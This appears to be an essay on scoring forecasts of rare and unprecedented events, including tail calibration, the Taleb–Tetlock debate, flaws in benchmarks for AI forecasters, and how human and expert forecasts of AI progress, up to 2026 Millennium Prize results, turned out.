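An inquiry that looked only at the accidents would praise Erik, even though his forecasts are useless. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and found it in news coverage of financial crises, storms and earthquakes. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

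Dora knows only the base rate, but a highly skilled forecaster can lose in the same way. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes that were partly predictable. One set of forecasts made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" set was always 2.5 standard deviations higher. Over all the outcomes, the average squared error was 0.67 for the best forecasts and 6.96 for the extremist ones. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecasts did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the best forecasts.

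Forecasters who expect to be judged only after disasters have a reason to exaggerate the risk. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that nobody checks their forecasts if no disaster happens, and they look wise if one does. A company could give its safety staff the same incentive by examining their forecasts only after incidents.

The remedy is to select forecasts for review without looking at their outcomes. A company could review every action to which its monitor gave at least a 5% chance of harm, together with a random sample of the rest. Lerch and colleagues also describe proper scores that give more weight to extremes. For example, one can score the stated probability that a value will exceed a high threshold on every occasion, whether or not it did. The best forecasts again rank first under these scores. But in most of the simulations, the weighted scores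 were no better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad, and the plain log score did particularly well.

### Tail calibration

Many disasters vary in size, so a forecaster can be right about how often they happen but wrong about how bad they are. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check both for forecasters who give a probability distribution for an amount, such as next month's losses.

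The examiner picks a high threshold t. For each outcome above t, let z be the probability, according to the forecast, that an outcome above t would be no larger than this one. If forecasts of severity are right, z should be below 0.1 a tenth of the time, below 0.2 a fifth of the time, and so on. The examiner then calculates, for each u between 0 and 1,

R(u) = (number of outcomes above t with z ≤ u) / (sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding t).

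Forecasts are tail calibrated if R(u) approaches u for every u as the threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome. (This is the basic version; stricter ones also require it to hold given particular information, such as the forecast itself.)

Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts whose stated probabilities of losing more than $10 million add up to 20. If 30 losses exceed $10 million, R(1) is 1.5, so the forecaster underestimated how often large losses occur. If z is above 0.9 for 15 of the 30, when only about three should be that high, the forecaster also underestimated their size.

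Ordinary tests can miss such errors. Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for any proper score, a forecast can have the wrong tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the true distribution's. Allen and colleagues compared two statistical corrections to rain forecasts for 112 European weather stations. Both were well calibrated overall, and their average scores differed by only about 1%. But the one with the slightly better score badly underestimated extreme rain, while the other was close to tail calibrated.

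One study of rainfall forecasts used 81,548 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. Its thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 millimetres of rain, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles, so only about 400 outcomes would have exceeded the highest. Its significance tests also assumed that the pairs were independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations. Raising the threshold gets closer to the extremes that matter but leaves fewer outcomes to check, and no finite dataset reaches the limit in the definition. For AI accidents, an examiner would need an agreed scale of harm, forecasts of the whole distribution, and probably hundreds of serious accidents.

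### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks scoring yes-or-no forecasts is largely irrelevant to extreme risks. He mainly criticizes the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose team won forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, partly by selecting "superforecasters" for their accuracy in earlier rounds.

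Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. The prediction and the bet are consistent if, for example, the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%, because the expected change is then 0.9 − 2 = −1.1%.

The gap between probability and expected loss can be much larger for fat-tailed quantities, whose extremes dominate the average. In the standard model, the chance of a loss above x falls in proportion to x^(−α). Losses above a threshold K then average K × α / (α − 1), which is 1.5K if α is 3 and 7.7K if α is 1.15. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. For thin-tailed quantities, such as those with a bell-shaped distribution, losses above a very high threshold average only slightly more than the threshold.

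This could change the earlier release decision, in which a $10 million delay was worthwhile if the chance of a $1 billion accident was above 1%. Suppose instead that $1 billion is the minimum cost of an accident, and α is 1.15. The average cost is then $7.7 billion, so the delay is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 0.13%. Showing that the chance is below 0.13% would take about 2,300 independent events without an accident, instead of 300.

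Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) apply the argument to pandemics, for which they put α below 1, in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They call it a "masquerade" to assess such risks with forecasting tournaments instead of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models tails directly. For risks that can spread through a whole system, they would require evidence that an action is harmless before anyone takes it.

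Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that their tournaments were never meant to measure tail risks. The organisers chose questions that would be settled soon, about events they judged to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb still needs probabilities. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo concede that some claims of risk are frivolous, and someone has to decide which ones. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. A rule about when to take precautions therefore depends on a tacit judgement of how likely the story is.

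Tetlock and colleagues use rough figures from their tournaments to illustrate the possible benefit of better judgement. Superforecasters who set their alarm threshold low enough to catch 84% of real threats would raise false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters. However, Tetlock and colleagues admit that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

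Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) deny in a further reply, *The Probability Conflation*, that the two approaches complement each other. They show that under fat tails, a small error in a probability can correspond to an enormous error in the size of the event. They also ask for proof that better probabilities help anyone decide. For example, they doubt that raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a practical difference.

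Taleb is right that a good tournament record on questions in the 10–90% range is little evidence of skill at judging 0.1% risks, and no evidence about the size of a disaster. But Tetlock is right that overseers can't avoid probabilities. The bound 3/n never reaches zero, so a regulator who demands evidence of no harm still has to decide how small a remaining risk to accept. Asking forecasters about several sizes of loss, such as $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, would show whether they expect disasters ten times as large to be ten times as rare or only slightly rarer. Taleb's objection would still apply above the highest figure, where the loss has no limit.

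### Flaws in tests of model forecasters

Testing forecasts of rare events requires so many outcomes that examiners are tempted to use past events. In a backtest, they ask a language model about events that happened after its training data ended. This gives thousands of results at once, but Paleka and colleagues found several ways information about the future can leak into the test.

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test reveals its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an examiner uses the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the examiner can know the answer in 2025 only if it is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in a set compiled by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues, had answers that could be inferred this way.

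Questions written afterwards from news reports have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Nobody would have thought to ask in advance whether a body would be found in a bin on a particular block in Detroit, so the question itself suggests that one was. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions without giving it any news, and it picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time.

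Search tools also leak later information, even when they are restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and allowed only pages from before October 2024, one result mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won that October. Stated training cutoffs are unreliable too. A model may also copy forecasts that people have posted online.

The questions are often a poor sample of what overseers need to know. *ForecastBench* (2024) is a regularly updated test of AI forecasters. Paleka and colleagues list 6,402 questions for it, half of which come from one database of armed conflicts and follow two templates. A model could do well on them without being good at judging new technology.

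Tests that pick out the top scorer can also reward bold guessing. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a test has a chance of two thirds or one third. A calibrated forecaster says 50% each time and has a log score of about 0.69 (lower is better). A forecaster who always says two thirds can expect a score of about 0.64 if that is the true chance and 0.87 if it isn't. The gamble is worse on average, but in a long test it beats the calibrated forecaster about half the time. If some models guess one way and some the other, a gambler will almost certainly come first. A national election can have the same effect as the coin toss, because it affects the answers to many questions about the following year.

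People respond to the same incentive. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that when only the top few forecasters win prizes, being closer to the true probabilities can lower a forecaster's chance of winning one.

In a forecasting contest about rare events, the best way to win is to gamble that nothing will happen. If the contest covers 20 independent events with a 1% chance each, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens, and the prize then goes to whoever gave the lowest probabilities.

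Paleka and colleagues don't prove that these flaws inflated any published result. They recommend testing models over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't decide the result, and using only questions whose answers could be known by the test date whichever way they turned out. The most reliable method is still to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, which for events with a 1% chance means waiting for hundreds of them.

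### Questions that resolve late or never

Some questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, won't resolve in time to be useful. Forecasts on these questions can instead be scored against other people's opinions. ForecastBench compares forecasts on unresolved questions with those of a human crowd, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest about threats to humanity, rewarded participants for predicting what others would say about the distant future. This can encourage careful work if forecasters expect the others to be careful too. But a forecaster whose estimate is better than the group's loses points for reporting it, and language models trained on much the same text may agree because they make the same mistakes.

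Another substitute is to check forecasts for logical consistency. If a model gives an accident a 4% chance by 2030 and a 3% chance by 2035, an examiner can see immediately that at least one figure is wrong. Paleka and colleagues describe current model forecasters as not very consistent, so such checks can find faults. But consistency, like coherence, doesn't guarantee calibration. Forecasts of 0.4% by 2030 and 0.5% by 2035 would pass the same check as forecasts of 40% and 50%.

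## Human forecasting tournaments and long-range forecasts

People can be well calibrated about politics, at least when they answer precise questions about the next few months and find out how they did. Most of the evidence comes from projects that Tetlock has run or helped run since the 1980s. In the first, political experts appeared badly overconfident.

### Expert Political Judgment

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, new edition 2017), Tetlock reported how well 284 experts had predicted political and economic events. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the project ran for almost 20 years. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or growing stronger, and the expert divided ten points among them. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives a total of about 29,000 predictions. A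 review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives 82,361, probably because it counts each of the three outcomes separately.

The experts' stated confidence was on average 12 percentage points higher than their accuracy, as Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) recall in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. The gap was over 20 points when experts made long-term forecasts in their own field, and about 3 points when they made short-term forecasts outside it. Because these two cases differ in both field and time span, comparing them can't show which made the gap larger. About 15% of the events that experts said had little or no chance of happening did happen.

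Tetlock also compared the experts with simple rules, such as always forecasting the base rate. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, and they struggled to outperform experts from other fields when forecasting in their own. But Tetlock and colleagues reject the popular version of the finding, that experts did no better than chimps throwing darts.

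In a review of the book, LeCompte writes that open-minded, self-critical experts consistently beat those who held rigidly to a doctrine, and that the rigid experts predicted too much change.

These experts had little reason or opportunity to become calibrated. Moore and colleagues point out that nobody rewarded them for accuracy, trained them to use a probability scale or gave them prompt feedback.

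### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next project provided all of these. In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament between five research groups. After two years, Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

Moore and colleagues analysed three years of the project's data, which included 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions. The volunteers were well educated, and 83% were men. IARPA wrote the questions, which stayed open for 114 days on average. Forecasters could update their answers as often as they liked, and they saw their Brier scores and leaderboard ranks after each question resolved.

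Moore and colleagues measured calibration by comparing the probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often such outcomes happened. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives 3%.) Earlier studies of overconfidence, mostly in laboratories, had found an average gap of 9 points. Even the volunteers who worked alone and received no training were overconfident by only 4.3 points.

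Most of the miscalibration was in the most confident forecasts. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, being certain of one answer means giving the other no chance, so each wrong forecast made with certainty meant that an "impossible" outcome had happened. Such outcomes were about as common here as in Tetlock's earlier project. Forecasts made with complete certainty were especially unreliable soon after a question opened.

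The 84% figure is less reliable than the number of forecasts suggests. About 7.8% of the forecasts, or nearly 39,000, expressed certainty, and roughly 6,000 of those were wrong. But these forecasts all concerned the same 344 questions, so one surprising election could have produced hundreds of errors.

It is also unclear why the volunteers were so well calibrated. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback was important, but calibration was good from the start, and people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first. Calibration was also almost unrelated to people's self-rated expertise on a question, so an organisation can't find calibrated overseers by asking who knows most about the subject.

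### How much precision the numbers carry

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a planned invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Many analysts still prefer words to numbers because they think numbers give a false impression of precision.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, tested this view on 764,448 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They divided the probability scale into a few equal bins, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. If the extra detail were noise, rounding would not make the scores worse.

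A two-bin scale corresponds to phrases such as "we assess", which convey only that something is more likely than not. A three-bin scale corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and a seven-bin scale to a list of terms, from "remote" to "almost certain", that US intelligence agencies have used. Rounding forecasts to the two-bin scale made the average score on a question 29% worse. The published version, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), covers 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions and gives similar results.

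| Number of bins | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| 3 | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| 7 | 2% | 0.5% | 40% |

*Average increase in Brier score after rounding, in the published version.*

The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event a 2% chance. The expected Brier score is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. With two bins, the forecast moves to 25%, which adds 0.23² = 0.0529 and makes the score almost four times as high. With seven bins, the forecast moves to about 7% and the score rises by only 14%. A few questions like this can dominate an average of percentage changes. The median increases for superforecasters were smaller but still substantial, at 142%, 55% and 10%.

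Seven categories captured nearly all the information in a typical forecaster's estimates. The average superforecaster became detectably less accurate when forecasts were rounded to fewer than about 11 bins, each nine percentage points wide. Superforecasters may be able to make even finer distinctions, because the test can detect small losses only in people who made many forecasts. After Friedman and colleagues controlled for overall accuracy, neither numeracy nor education predicted how much precision a person's forecasts contained.

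The result for small probabilities is less encouraging. Friedman and colleagues looked separately at forecasts below about 14% and above about 86%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding these to the midpoints of their bins, about 7% and 93%, improved the Brier score on the median question by 0.5% and the log score by 7.5%. The average Brier score got slightly worse, so some of the detail was useful, but the typical volunteer who said 1% would have done at least as well to say 7%. Superforecasters' extreme forecasts did contain useful detail, but the study can't show whether they could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. The average forecast also looked only 76 days ahead.

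### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Old long-range forecasts are usually hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has found that they are often too vague to check, and that the data needed to check the precise ones may no longer exist.

Tetlock had some long-range forecasts that were precise enough to score. As a sideline to his work on expert judgement, he had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of border changes and secessions. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score the forecasts for all three time spans, about 6,500 judgements in total. They counted people as experts on a topic if they had worked on it professionally. By that standard, 15 of the 47 people were experts on nuclear proliferation,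 and 9 of the 34 asked about borders were experts on that topic.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a fair chance. Someone might have known 25 years ahead which countries were closest to building a nuclear bomb, whereas nobody could have named the US president that far ahead. They compared the forecasters with two rules, one that always predicts no change and one that always gives the base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

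| Topic and time span | Share that happened | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

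*Brier scores; lower is better.*

Experts were better than non-experts at forecasting nuclear proliferation, but not border changes. In forecasts over 25 years, nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, experts were wrong 23% of the time and non-experts 45%.

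Nearly all of this advantage came from better discrimination. Averaged over the three time spans, the experts' Brier score was better by 0.023, and better calibration accounted for only 0.001 of that. Both groups were well calibrated, so checking only their calibration would hardly have revealed that one group knew much more than the other.

Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, but the raw scores overstate the fall, because more events happen in 25 years than in 5, which itself makes the questions harder. Comparing forecasters with the base-rate rule adjusts for this. On borders, forecasters beat the rule by about a third at 10 years but only about an eighth at 25. Nuclear experts beat it by two thirds at 10 years and still by half at 25.

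A measure of discrimination alone shows the same difference. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, reports what amounts to the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Between 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the figure fell from 98% to 97% for nuclear experts and from 93% to 89% for non-experts. For forecasts about borders, it fell from 86% to 75%.

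Tetlock and colleagues favour an explanation from one of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, who thinks expertise helps most when causes are fairly regular but not obvious. A country that wants nuclear weapons has to go through known technical steps that specialists can watch for. Borders change in many different ways, and few people know the politics of Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Spain equally well.

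This is thin evidence for a general claim. The nuclear results depend on just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The forecasters spent about an hour on each set of questions, roughly a minute per country. Tetlock and colleagues attribute the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all judgements were zeros, which could mean anything from one in a billion to almost 5%.

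Many forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 20% risk over 5 years becomes 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula implies. The risk may have been falling, but Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people stayed too close to their first number. An overseer who thinks carefully about the chance of an accident this year could make the same mistake when estimating the chance over the next ten years.

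One question from 1997 was whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which nobody had done since 1945. Nuclear experts put the chance at 5% over 10 years and 11% over 25, while non-experts said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts got the better average Brier score, 0.01 compared with 0.06. If one had happened in the first ten years, the non-experts would have done better, scoring 0.73 to the experts' 0.85. The ranking depends on a single outcome, which is weak evidence of whose estimates were more accurate. Even if the risk had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without an attack.

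### Familiar kinds of change

Apart from those about nuclear war, nearly all these questions concern one-off events with close precedents. The Good Judgment Project asked, for example, whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope and who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012. Forecasters could look up how often favourites had lost earlier conclaves and elections.

Many of the questions also asked whether something would change by a certain date, and the answer to such questions is often "no". In the long-range study, someone who always predicted no change would have been right about 88% of the nuclear questions and 77% of the border questions over 25 years. IARPA left out questions that it considered too easy, so the status quo was a less reliable guide in its tournament. Forecasters there still became more accurate as deadlines approached, and Moore and colleagues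 note that the passage of time can itself be useful information. If a treaty needs six months of negotiation and the deadline is in two weeks, a forecaster can predict that it will miss the deadline while knowing little about its terms.

On ordinary political questions, forecasters can use precedents and deadlines to choose a sensible starting point, and can be calibrated by moving away from it only when they have a good reason. An unprecedented event offers no such starting point, so forecasters' good calibration on ordinary questions is weak evidence that they would be calibrated about it.

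Moore and colleagues also don't report results by novelty, so their average could hide poor calibration on a few unfamiliar questions. Overconfidence of 20 points on 17 of the 344 questions would have added only one point to that average.

The usual reply is that the distinction between ordinary and unprecedented events is artificial. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite the argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class. For example, no earlier conclave had the same cardinals choosing a successor to a pope who had just resigned. Forecasters had to decide which past cases were relevant, and they did this well enough to be calibrated on questions ranging from North Korean weapons tests to Chinese economic growth. Perhaps they have a general skill at finding useful comparisons, which would also help with events that look unprecedented.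 Consistent with this, Friedman and colleagues found that neither the region nor the topic of a question strongly predicted how much precision forecasts could support.

The border questions offer it some further support. Forecasters found them harder than the nuclear questions and discriminated less well, but their calibration was about as good, which suggests that they knew to be less confident. They did underestimate how much would change in the first five years, giving possible changes an average probability of about 7% when 10% happened.

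But even borders had changed many times before 1997. The reply is right that novelty is a matter of degree, as Knight also thought, but the degree can still matter. Someone estimating the chance of a new kind of AI accident can compare it with accidents from other new technologies, and may choose the comparison as carefully as any tournament forecaster. The tournaments tested that skill on questions where good comparisons were available, so they did not test whether forecasters can tell when there are none.

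## Forecasts of AI progress and other novel events, scored afterwards

Since 2022, forecasters have put probabilities on several things that no AI system had ever done, and AI systems have now done some of them. These forecasts are among the few about unprecedented events that anyone can check. Most were too low, although people also overestimated AI in some respects, as well as other technologies.

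### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics made forecasts about threats to humanity. The tournament had four stages over four months, and its incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The organisers summarise the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

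Some of the resolved questions were about AI. Three were about scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) covering competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU) and questions about long passages of text (QuALITY). Another was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

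| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

*Probability that each group gave to what happened.*

Giving a low probability to what happened isn't always a mistake. If a question divides the possible scores into ten ranges, a forecaster with no idea of the answer can sensibly give each range 10%. The stronger evidence against the forecasters is that AI did better than they expected all four times.

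Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. We can't tell from the AI results alone whether the AI experts knew more or were just readier to believe in rapid change.

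Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

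The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change rule would have given an olympiad gold medal zero probability. It can still score better on average, because a few complete failures on unprecedented events have little effect among dozens of questions where little changed.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had given much lower estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, for example, that would have been a reason to believe the lower figures. The test was fairly weak, since 38 questions, several of them driven by the same trends, can't rank 169 people reliably. More questions resolve in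 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### One year ahead

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI, surveyed 421 people on what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results.

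| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
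| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks but not on revenue or public opinion. The revenue forecast was off partly because it started from an out-of-date figure, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure, at the high end of the growth rates people were assuming, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

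An accurate median doesn't show that individual forecasters were calibrated, because half could have been far too high and the other half far too low, each with great confidence. The survey also asked for probabilities on whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three decisions by one company are a small sample, but most of the error came from the weapons question, which matters most for safety.

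In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar mistake. Biology and biosecurity experts predicted that an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems in about 2030, but tests found that a model released in April 2025 already could. The median expert had put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached that level. Anyone who used 0.3% because the capability seemed years away was therefore using a fifth of the risk implied by the experts' own forecasts.

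The accuracy of a crowd's forecasts seems to depend a great deal on who is in the crowd. The AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has a more conventional panel, with over 330 computer scientists, economists and other specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews forecasts he made for that panel in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher score than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted the 2025 figure almost exactly, months before the panel made its forecasts.

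Todd compares several groups' forecasts of AI progress over about 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the rate had passed $100 billion by July.

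Todd scores five of his own formal forecasts. Three were within his stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He also points out that he and most other forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. No AI system had solved any, so an AI solution to one would be unprecedented.

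Few people expected AI to solve a problem of this kind soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date was about 2054. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast for *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 people. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights.

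In mid-2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the solution in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The company had set its system to work on all six remaining problems, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026).

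A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it "working with Claude", the company's AI model, according to his statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library had checked it with several independent programs. They certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean and that the proof is correct.

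A single 5% event is not very surprising, since about one in 20 such events should happen. Two solutions in eleven weeks are harder to explain as luck. If the six problems had been independent and equally hard, a 5% chance of solving at least one would have implied about a 0.1% chance of solving two or more. They were not independent, because an AI system good enough to solve one of them was much more likely to solve another. The second solution is therefore weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks, but it still makes it unlikely that the first was a fluke.

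### What the Millennium questions asked

Forecasters can be surprised by an event and still get an excellent score. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his answers of 2%, 40% and 80%. He took "solved" to mean recognised by the Clay Institute, which waits until a solution has been published for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. No solution published after 2025 could meet that condition by the end of 2027, so he put the chance for 2027 close to zero.

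Mayland will probably be right. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and in early December the prizes for the AI-assisted solutions were still unclaimed, as the Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports. If the question resolves "no" for 2027, his Brier score will be 0.02² = 0.0004. Mayland read the rules carefully, but someone who took his 2% as an estimate of what AI could do in mathematics by 2027 would have been badly misled. An overseer could make the same mistake by taking a low probability that a regulator will confirm an accident by a certain date as a low probability of an accident, since the investigation may run past that date.

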